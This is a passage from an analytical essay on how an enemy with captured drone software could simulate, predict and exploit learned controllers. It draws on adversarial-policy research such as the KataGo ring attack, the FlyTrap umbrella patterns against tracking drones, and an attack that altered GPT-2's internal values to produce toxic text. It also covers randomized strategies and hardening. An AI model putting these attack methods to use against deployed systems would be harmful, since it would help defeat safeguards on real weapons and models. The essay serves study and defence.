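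In later tests, called Have Remy, the X-62A dodged simulated missiles. The programs had trained in simplified simulators whose physics varied at random, in the hope that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range. A fighter pilot who took part told Aerospace America that the aircraft mostly behaved as expected. Some manoeuvres surprised the crews. Once, to turn left, the program banked right and pushed the nose down, which left them floating out of their seats. The crews were surprised because no pilot would fly like that, but the simulator may still have predicted it. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers recreated the observed behaviour in simulation and had corrected programs ready within hours. Lockheed Martin makes the software and has an interest in the result, though the Air Force participants also said that the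 training had carried over to flight.

All these flights were easier to forecast than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A flew without real sensors, jamming or uncooperative opponents. The aircraft has since used a real infrared sensor to find a real T-38 jet, carrying out 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The article does not mention the T-38 trying to get away.

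Drone races should be easier to simulate because the gates don't move. In June 2022, Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its developers had first flown it among motion-capture cameras, measured how its real movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those errors to the simulator for another round of training. A change in lighting could still have disrupted its vision system. In April 2025, a drone with a single camera, built at Delft University of Technology, beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi.

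A small interceptor aircraft is closer to the weapons an enemy would want to predict. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a network to steer a model aeroplane with a 1.7-metre wingspan into other drones. The network receives position estimates based on camera images, along with the aircraft's own speed and attitude, and directly sets the throttle and control surfaces. To build the simulator, they flew the aircraft three times and measured how it responded to the controls. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the resulting flight model scored about 0.8 for lift but no more than 0.12 for sideways force. They judged this good enough because they would train the network to cope with variations of up to 30 per cent in the aircraft's properties.

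The first flights went badly, partly because the aircraft's computer sent the network fresh measurements 10 to 20 times a second, while in training they had arrived 40 to 50 times a second. Matching the two rates was one of the main corrections. The detector also did worse than expected, especially from behind, where an aircraft looks very thin. To separate the two problems, van Hamersveld and colleagues calculated where an imaginary target would appear in the camera image and gave the network that position instead of the detector's. The aircraft flew through a stationary imaginary target in five of six attempts. The rough model of the aircraft had therefore been good enough for steering, and much of the remaining trouble came from what the camera could see.

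### An enemy's own simulator

An enemy who has captured a drone and its software could follow the same method. It could repair the drone or build a replica, fly it a few times and fit a model to the measurements. It could also use the captured camera to film its own trucks in local weather, and that footage may be a better guide to the coming battle than the owner's footage from a test range.

The enemy would have the most difficulty finding mistakes in its own simulation. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes moving a trained program to a new simulator, which has to supply inputs in the form the program expects, accept its commands and reproduce the physics well enough. If an enemy ran the interceptor's network at 15 measurements a second, as its developers at first did, it would see an aircraft that flies badly and might conclude that the real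 one does too. The developers could see from their own aircraft that something was wrong. The enemy would have to compare its simulations with recordings of real attacks, which would show what the drone did but not what its camera recorded.

An owner who makes a drone robust against errors in the owner's simulator also makes it easier to predict with an enemy's. A network that flies much the same way when the aircraft's properties change by 30 per cent will also do so in a simulator that gets those properties wrong by 30 per cent. An enemy with an intact drone could probably predict the steering of a single drone nearly as well as the owner could. It would have more trouble predicting the detector, and much more with a group of drones whose messages it can't read.

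### Exact moves, tendencies and outcomes

A simulation's usefulness depends on what the enemy wants to forecast. Forecasting exact moves, such as a drone turning left at 12:04:31 and diving on the second truck, requires almost every input in the table of missing inputs. It can work for a few seconds, or for longer while feedback is holding a drone on one target, but the RAND model shows how a single threshold can ruin such a forecast. Lockheed Martin's engineers reproduced the X-62A's behaviour after the flight, when they knew what had happened, but an enemy has to forecast behaviour beforehand.

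Tendencies are easier to forecast, as the interceptor shows. In both simulation and real flight, its network went to full throttle at once, swung the rudder rapidly from side to side, and reduced the throttle if it lost the target for long. An enemy who had watched only the simulation would have learned that a drop in throttle meant the aircraft had lost its target. Not every simulated pattern reappeared so clearly. In simulation the network did best when chasing a target from behind and much worse when approaching at an angle or head-on. In real flight, however, it passed within 1.3 metres of an imaginary moving target from the side and within 0.8 metres of one nearly head-on, though there were only eight attempts, so these results could be luck.

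A forecast of outcomes estimates how often the attack succeeds. In simulation, the interceptor caught 78 per cent of targets that manoeuvred hard. Van Hamersveld and colleagues counted three successes in six attempts against a real aircraft whose pilot was trying to avoid the interceptor. In one failure, the interceptor had chased a bird or another aircraft, neither of which the simulator included. Success was also defined differently. In simulation it meant coming within 3 metres, whereas in the real flights the pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the distances estimated from video stills were about 3, 6 and 8 metres. Three successes in six are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 88 per cent, so there were too few flights to show whether the simulator was right. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 flights. An army under attack from hundreds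 of such drones could collect that many observations from the attacks themselves, without funding any flights.

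## Finding one weakness instead of mapping everything

An enemy with a stolen copy of the software can automatically search for one decoy, route or manoeuvre that reliably defeats the drones, without having to predict their behaviour in general.

### Training against a frozen copy

The usual tool for such a search is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. It normally has trouble with contests because an opponent that is also learning keeps changing, so a manoeuvre that once won may stop working. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* that policies trained this way can forget how to beat earlier opponents or keep cycling through the same strategies. A stolen copy does not change, so a policy can train against it as a fixed part of the environment.

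Schilling and Zimmermann's two-line loop shows why. Since the network N is fixed, the first line can go inside the second, and the enemy's own action, a, becomes another input to the physics:

x_k = P(x_{k−1}, N(x_{k−1}), a_k) = Q(x_{k−1}, a_k)

Q contains both the physics and the drone's software, so the enemy only has to choose a. This turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out this reduction and points out that the enemy needs only to be able to run Q, not to know its formula.

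The enemy's policy starts as a network with random weights, so at first it acts more or less at random. The simulator runs thousands of engagements between this policy and the copy, and records every action and who won. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that tended to lead to wins more likely. These steps repeat until the win rate stops rising.

Suppose a drone dodges left 70 per cent of the time, and an interceptor catches it by guessing the correct side. If the drone dodged each way equally often, no interceptor could catch it more than half the time. An interceptor trained against this drone would soon learn to always go left, and would catch it 70 per cent of the time. This is the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against one known, fixed opponent, but it would never catch a drone that always dodged right. Researchers call a policy trained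 only to beat one particular opponent an adversarial policy, however well or badly it does against others. Training may not find the best response, so the trained policy's success rate shows only that the opponent is at least that exploitable.

The method needs an opponent that doesn't change, and carefully engineered systems tend to stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

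### The robot that won lying down

Gleave and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play simple contests. The contests were a penalty kick, two kinds of sumo wrestling, and one in which a two-legged runner had to reach a finish line while another robot tried to block it. The robots under attack, called victims, had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents, which was supposed to prepare them for all kinds of play. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long. They had black-box access to the victim, and their only feedback was whether they had won.

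In the blocking game, the attacker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner failed to get past it in 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent against a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value. The runner then beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games, but lost more often to normal blockers. The attacker had hardly been in the runner's way, so the runner had been losing because of what it observed. The attacker's posture also had to suit this particular victim rather than merely be unfamiliar, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of these games.

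The method worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were also harder to beat this way.

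Gleave and colleagues relate a victim's vulnerability to how many of its inputs the attacker can influence. A truck that fills 40 by 15 pixels accounts for only 1,800 of the more than one million color values in a drone's camera image, so the drone may be less vulnerable than the size of the image suggests.

### Beating the best Go program

The board game Go is a better test than simulated robots of the claim that enough training leaves an enemy nothing to exploit, because nobody thought the robots played perfectly. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. It had learned by playing against itself, much as the engineer in the online discussion wanted to train the drones' commander.

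KataGo can choose a move straight from its network or first look ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers trained in 2022 to beat the Go program KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

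They repeated the training against the repaired program, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The new attacker found a different weakness, which also worked on the original program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

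Search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and a drone has a fraction of a second to act.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

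These results are strong evidence against the engineer's claim of near-optimal play. Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics chip. Battles are messier than Go, so a drone commander trained by the same method would probably have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so we can't use their win rates to estimate how vulnerable other systems are.

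Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. An owner who flies a drone hundreds of times against cooperative test pilots could likewise miss a fault that a deliberate search would find.

The second attacker took 2,223 days of computing on a V100 chip, or 14 per cent of what KataGo had needed. A thousand V100s would finish in just over two days. At a dollar an hour each, renting them would cost about $53,000, the price of four to eleven Hornets. A search against a drone might cost much more, because its simulator has to produce camera images, whereas a Go position is a grid of stones.

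### What reading the weights adds

Neither experiment required the victim's weights, so a captor with a sealed but working drone could in principle search for a weakness the same way, as long as it could connect the drone to a simulator and run enough engagements. But a single drone runs in real time, while a program copied from it can run on thousands of computers at once. For this kind of search, being able to make many copies may matter more than being able to read the weights.

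In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured what an attacker gains from access to its victim's internal state. They trained 20 victims to play a football video game for 50 million time steps each, then trained four kinds of attacker against them for just as long. One kind received only the state of the game. Another also received the victim's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing. A third received the values in the last layer of the victim's network, and the fourth received all of this information.

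All the attackers with inside information did better than those without it. The two kinds that received the network's internal values did best. They scored as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up with higher scores.

These attackers kept receiving the victim's internal values while they played. That was easy in the football game, where both sides receive the same picture of the pitch. In a battle, an enemy would have to run its copy alongside the real drone and feed it the live images from the drone's camera, which the enemy can only guess. Casper and colleagues did not test whether an attacker trained with those values still does better when it has to play without them.

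The advantage was also smaller in their other experiment, in which attackers altered the internal values of GPT-2, an early language model, to make it write toxic text. Attackers that could read those values learned faster, but by the end of training they did no better than those that couldn't.

Casper and colleagues expected such methods to help developers more than attackers, because normally only developers have access to a system's internals. An army that loses intact drones cannot rely on its enemy lacking that access.

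### Bystanders, written rewards and agents with memory

The attackers in these experiments played directly against their victims. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders instead. In simulations based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the bystanders took no part in the fighting and influenced the victims only through their shared surroundings. They could observe only part of the game and had no access to the developers' measure of success, so Peng and colleagues rewarded them for signs that the victims were failing, such as damage or delays.

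The bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft maps. In a driving simulator, the reduction was 80 per cent on a motorway and 40 per cent at a junction. Adding bystanders, or giving the victims a harder task, made the attack easier. If this carries over to drones that must avoid collisions, an enemy might disrupt a group of them with aircraft that never attack. But Peng and colleagues worked only in simulation, and a drone's owner can set it to treat any unknown aircraft as hostile.

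A search also needs a score to improve, and learning can be slow when the score records only a win or a loss. Experts used to write more detailed scoring formulas by hand. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposes formulas and another compares how well attackers train with each. For simulated sumo, the first model proposed subtracting points when the attacker tilted and adding points when it unbalanced the victim. Jiang and colleagues also look for the moments that matter most, by replacing the victim's action with a random one and measuring how much worse the victim does. They report higher success rates than earlier methods in several simulated contests. The main benefit for an enemy with a copy is needing less expertise to run the search.

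Attacks that alter what a policy observes are older, going back to work by Huang and colleagues in 2017. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites later research in which policies trained to resist such attacks were still vulnerable.

Newer agents might be harder to mislead because they have a memory. DreamerV3, for example, has a world model, a learned model of how its surroundings change. It keeps a running summary of what it has observed, so a single altered image has less effect. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that this memory weakened attacks that treat each image separately. One older attack of this kind lowered a simulated walking robot's score by less than 2 per cent.

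Their own attack first uses the agent's weights to find 32 patterns that lower the agent's estimate of its prospects, then adds changing mixtures of these patterns to the images as the robot walks. This lowered the robot's score by 26 per cent, from 952 to about 704. An older attack that adds the same pattern to every image lowered the score by 23 per cent, so an attacker could do much of the damage without calculating anything while the robot walks. Both effects were much smaller than KataGo's defeats. The attacker also changed the image data directly, which somebody standing under a drone cannot do.

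### Umbrellas that draw a drone closer

FlyTrap, the attack on tracking drones by Shaoyuan Xie and others at the University of California, Irvine, works from outside the drone by putting a printed pattern in front of its camera. The drones in the study follow a person at a constant distance. A neural network draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. When the person opens an umbrella with the right pattern, the network instead draws the box around a small part of the pattern. The software treats the smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

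*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) began with white-box access to four publicly available tracking networks. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, moving it forward until the tracking box, which the pattern had shrunk, returned to its original size. The drone ended up within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in every test. But the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some tests met that standard before the drone moved. Coming within half a metre was a better measure of success. Two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached achieved this every time, while the patterns without that feature never did.

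Xie and colleagues then tried their umbrellas on three consumer drones whose software they had not seen, with ten flights for each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

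Ten flights show the true rates only roughly, since six successes in ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But these were real flights by commercial drones, which are much better evidence than tests on digitally altered images. The attack evidently works on at least some drones, even when the attacker doesn't have their code.

However, the drones were civilian models, chosen because they were leading consumer products, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*. DJI responded that its products are not intended for military use. The patterns on the umbrella worked well at up to about 20 metres, so the umbrella also has to be close. Most importantly, an attack drone is meant to reach its target, so drawing it closer would not help the people underneath. The result matters more for surveillance drones, which an enemy could pull within range of a net and capture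 for their software.

### Using the same weakness on another program

An enemy may have last month's software, or a copy from a different model of drone. Its usefulness then depends on whether an attack found on one program also works on another.

Patterns fitted more closely to one network worked less well on others. The patterns that Xie and colleagues designed to keep working at close range averaged 54 per cent on recorded video against the networks they were made for, but only 4 per cent against other networks. Simpler patterns scored 34 per cent against the networks they were made for and 13 per cent against others. The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones used one of these simpler patterns, which looks roughly like a standing person.

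Go programs gave a partly similar result. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its standard would have won no games. The attack on the latest version of KataGo also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one.

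People used the attack against other programs far more successfully than the attacking program did. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to make and capture the ring without a computer's help. He then won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The attacker's exact moves were suited to KataGo, but the idea behind them also worked against programs trained by other teams.

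An owner therefore cannot assume that an old copy of its code is harmless in enemy hands. A finely tuned camouflage pattern may stop working after an update, but an enemy that works out why the pattern worked may be able to adapt it. The same experience shows that people can carry out an attack found by computer. If a search finds a manoeuvre simple enough to explain, an army can teach it to truck drivers.

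### From a perfect simulator to one attempt

A simulated Go board is identical to the real one, so an attacker can rehearse as often as it likes, and everything it learns still holds in the real game. Wang and colleagues also show how much a small error in the rehearsal can lower an attacker's win rate. Their first attacker, which made KataGo pass early, played against KataGo limited to 8 visits per move. It won 88 per cent of games when it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo with the same search, but 15 per cent when its predictions left out KataGo's search entirely.

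The ring attack relied on the same wrong assumption but was much less sensitive to it, and still won 72 per cent of games against a victim using ten million visits. In a battle, only weaknesses that can be exploited despite large prediction errors would be of much use, because the enemy's simulator will always be somewhat wrong. An enemy can look for such weaknesses by training attacks in many simulators with different physics and lighting, and keeping only those that work in all of them.

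There are few results from air combat or drones. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes a dogfight, run only in simulation, in which a learned policy trained against an opponent with fixed rules. One of the rules, meant for safety, kept the opponent from flying too low. The policy learned to exploit it, which the opponent's designers presumably never intended. In tests from 400 starting positions against eight versions of the opponent, the policy came out ahead of every version but did much worse against some than others. The low-altitude rule affected the results more than any other difference between the versions.

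Sánchez Roncero and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm ran the closest test in real flight. They trained a pursuer and an evader in simulation, each against a collection of frozen opponents, and randomly varied the drones' mass, drag and motor response. Without further tuning, they then flew the policies on two real drones, each about 10 centimetres across, in 42 flights with various pairings. The main pursuer caught the evader trained by the same method in all five of their flights. Against an evader trained by a slightly different method, it made two captures in five flights and left the arena in two of the others.

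These flights show that a policy can learn in simulation to beat opponents whose controllers stay fixed, and then beat them in real flight. But cameras around the arena gave both drones accurate positions, and the arena's longest side was under 5 metres. The pursuers had also learned to fly well in general, so the flights do not show that anyone can find a weakness in one controller and exploit it in reality.

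Two other projects have similar limits. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also moved pursuit and evasion policies from simulation to real drones without tuning, again in an arena with motion-capture cameras. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned interceptors did better than hand-written ones, but its real pursuer chased a virtual evader, according to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues. No published experiment seems to have trained an attacker against a copy of one drone's controller and then flown it against the original.

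Tang and colleagues warn that policies trained against unchanging opponents tend to be brittle and do badly against new tactics. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues measured something similar in simulation by testing each training method's policies against opponents trained by the other methods. In whichever role they did worse, pursuer or evader, policies trained against a varied collection of opponents won 59 per cent of the time, and those trained only against the latest opponent won 27 per cent. This brittleness would badly hurt an enemy that trained against stolen software, but only if the owner had since changed that software.

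Owners have done little testing of this either. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, argues that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active. It describes automated searches for a model's failures as usable, but lists jamming and deception of sensors among the next steps.

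The enemy's chance of success also depends on how many tricks it can try. Suppose it finds ten that work in the simulator, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of working outdoors. If it has to pick one for a decisive battle, its chance of success is 20 per cent. If it can first test all ten on real drones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. An army that faces hundreds of attacks a month can run such tests, and Russian lorry drivers have been doing something similar with their zebra stripes. But each test gives the owner a chance to notice, and an enemy that holds its trick back, as Comiter expects, has to use it without knowing whether it works.

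## Randomness, hardening and updates after a leak

An owner who expects drones to be captured intact can assume from the start that the enemy has the software, and try to build a force that works anyway. Cryptographers have made the same assumption about ciphers since the nineteenth century.

### The cipher and the key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is useful because armies lose machines and manuals, and replacing them all takes years, while changing a key takes a minute.

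Ciphers can meet this standard because changing one bit of the key scrambles the whole message differently, and there are too many keys to try. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer testing 10¹⁵ keys a second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all. For a good cipher, reading the algorithm gives the enemy no practical shortcut.

A learned controller has two things that resemble a key, the seed and the mission data. Both are small and easy to change, but much of the drone's behaviour doesn't depend on them. For example, a paint pattern that hides a truck from the detector works whatever the seed is. The weights would also make a poor key, because every drone carries them and because, in the RAND experiment, an attacker without them did nearly as much damage as one who had them.

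A weapon also has to act where the enemy can see it. An encrypted message looks like noise, but a drone reveals its choice when it swerves, and a fast enough interceptor can then follow it. Secrecy therefore helps only until the drone starts to move. The drone also has few options, so an enemy has an even chance of guessing whether it will swerve left or right, compared with practically no chance of guessing a cipher key.

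### Matching pennies

Game theorists study this kind of guessing with a game called matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The same game models an interceptor that has to predict which way a drone will dodge.

Suppose the drone follows a fixed rule, however complicated, such as one that combines the digits of pi with the time of day. An enemy with a copy of the rule can run it on the same inputs and catch the drone every time.

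Now suppose the drone dodges each way half the time, using a secret seed. If the interceptor goes left with probability q, its chance of a catch is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

For every q, the enemy catches the drone only half the time, even if it reads the program and simulates a billion dodges. It would do as well by guessing without a copy. The drone is using a mixed strategy, which means it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The enemy gains nothing from the leak here unless it also gets the seed.

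Some random number generators can be predicted from their past outputs. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, which is common in simulation software, can work out its whole internal state. A dodge reveals much less than a full output, but the owner can easily avoid the risk by using a cryptographic generator.

Deciding whether drones should share a seed is harder. In the critic's war game from the online discussion, two allies have lost their radio link, and an ally who sees an empty road has to guess whether the enemy is at home or on the other road. Suppose each guesses "home" with probability g. If the enemy attacks, one ally sees it and the other has to guess the right road, so they win with probability 1 − g. If the enemy stays at home, both have to guess "home", which happens with probability g if they share a seed and g² if they draw separately. If they choose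 g to do equally well against both moves, they have a 50 per cent chance of winning with a shared seed and about 38 per cent with separate ones. Sharing a seed therefore raises their chance of winning by 12 percentage points, but an enemy who reads the seed from either machine wins every time the link is down.

### Two routes of unequal value

Real choices are rarely as even as heads and tails. Suppose a drone can take route A to a target worth 3 points or route B to one worth 1, and the enemy can block one route:

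| | Enemy blocks A | Enemy blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone takes A | 0 | 3 |
| Drone takes B | 1 | 0 |

An enemy who has read a fixed rule blocks the route it specifies, so the drone scores 0. If the drone takes route A with probability p, it averages 1 − p when the enemy blocks A and 3p when the enemy blocks B. An enemy who knows p will block the route that gives the drone the lower average. The owner therefore does best by making the two averages equal, with p = 1/4, and the drone then averages 0.75 whichever route the enemy blocks.

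The drone does best to take the better route, A, only one time in four, because A is the route the enemy most wants to block. If the drone split its flights evenly, the enemy could hold its average score to 0.5 by blocking A every time. With the one-in-four mix, the drone averages at least 0.75 whatever the enemy does, and the enemy can hold it to that by blocking A three-quarters of the time.

This protection lowers a drone's average score if the enemy has no copy of the software. Against an enemy who blocks each route half the time, a drone that always takes A averages 1.5, twice as much as the mixture. If nobody blocks either route, always taking A scores 3 and the mixture averages 1.5. An owner who is sure that the software has not leaked should therefore send every drone down A, although every drone will score 0 if the owner is wrong.

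Randomness helps less as the second option gets worse. For routes worth a and b, the guaranteed average is a × b ÷ (a + b). If B is worth 0.1, the guaranteed average is just under 0.1, and if B is worth nothing, no mixture guarantees anything. For example, a drone ten metres from its target has only one useful direction to fly in. Randomness also does little to protect the detector. The owner could shift or rescale each image at random before the network processes it, but an enemy with a copy would look for a pattern that works under most of these changes, and a pattern for outdoor use already has to work under changes of angle and light.

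### How near self-trained software gets to perfect play

The engineer in the online discussion expected software that had trained against itself to be near-optimal. One way to test this is to measure its exploitability, which is how much more a best response wins than it would against perfect play. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this formula:

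exploitability = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] ÷ 2

J is the first player's average score. π₁ and π₂ are the software's policies as first and second player, and π₁′ and π₂′ are the opponent's policies in those roles. The first term is the highest score an opponent can get when it plays first, and the second is the lowest score it can hold the software to when it plays second. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than break even over both roles. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is (1 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1, the highest possible.

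The same game shows how self-training can go wrong. If a program learns to play rock, its opponent learns to play paper, which makes scissors the best reply, then rock again. Researchers therefore developed training methods based on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues compared several of these with ordinary methods, which make successful actions more likely and reward the program for keeping some randomness. They used five games with hidden information, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. In 7,000 training runs, the game-theory methods did no better than the ordinary ones, and most did worse.

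This supports the engineer's view, because it suggests that ordinary self-training can produce policies that are hard to exploit. But four of the five games were quite similar, and all were small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly in under two minutes. Nobody can do that for Go or a battle, where training attackers against a policy gives only a minimum estimate of how exploitable it is.

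Long contests where useful feedback is rare are harder to learn. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that changing where practice games start can reduce exploitability in such cases, but can also bias the strategy the program learns, a problem for which the paper offers a remedy. Drone developers would be tempted to use the same shortcut, since most of a simulated flight is uneventful. A program that practised mainly ambushes might then learn the wrong odds for ordinary flights.

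The best evidence for the engineer comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. The critic had recommended it as a model of feints and reinforcements in war. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos draws its opening set-up and its moves at random from learned probabilities. During development, the researchers found that letting the randomness fall too quickly often made the program easy to exploit.

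Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks so that he had time to look for weaknesses. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned more if he won. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. A fixed program that randomizes its moves can evidently withstand a determined expert. But Niemeijer had no copy of the program, and he played only 20 games, whereas Ataraxos played 163 million in training. KataGo also withstood strong human players until an automated search found the ring attack.

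Human experts can learn a lot from a program they are free to study. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, spent months studying KataGo and then beat it 2–1 in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Shin said KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. He also said he could not be confident of beating it consistently. Three games are too few to show whether he could.

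### Repairing KataGo

After researchers published the ring attack, KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, started from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94 per cent of games even without looking ahead.

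Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also tried a more thorough repair of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. These were the results, with visits again measuring how far KataGo looks ahead:

| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
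|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |

The "gift" attack exploited a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marked the moves that the rule forbids. Training this attacker took 6 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

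The repairs made attacks harder. The original attacker won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and none of the new attackers won as often against that much search. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds that the 65 per cent in the first row falls to 27 per cent when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. But a drone has little time to look ahead, and at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play, the attackers still won most games.

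The program also failed to learn a general defence in nine rounds of training. Each version learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually losing only a few per cent of games, but the next attacker won with a ring of a slightly different size or with different stones inside it. A teacher can explain the defence to a beginner, and people find the variations about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore such positions.

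Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. An owner can therefore block a known trick with far less computing than an enemy needs to find a new one, but the enemy needs only one that works. Peng and colleagues also found that simple retraining gave poor protection against their disruptive bystanders. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people could now more or less beat the strongest Go programs by playing messy, seemingly stupid moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). A livestream remark is weaker evidence than the experiments, but this one agrees with them.

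### What robustness costs

Hardening can also make software worse at its ordinary job. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares ordinary and hardened policies for four simulated robots. The hardened ones trained against an attacker that slightly altered their sensor readings. The last column of this table follows from the scores:

| Robot | Normal score, ordinary → hardened | Worst score under attack, ordinary → hardened | Hardening pays if attacks affect more than |
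|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 2,101 | 79 → 1,001 | 52% of runs |
| Walker | 4,662 → 2,095 | 336 → 1,270 | 73% of runs |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 → 1,412 | −213 → 1,079 | 74% of runs |
| Ant | 5,381 → 1,709 | −3,107 → 1,648 | 44% of runs |

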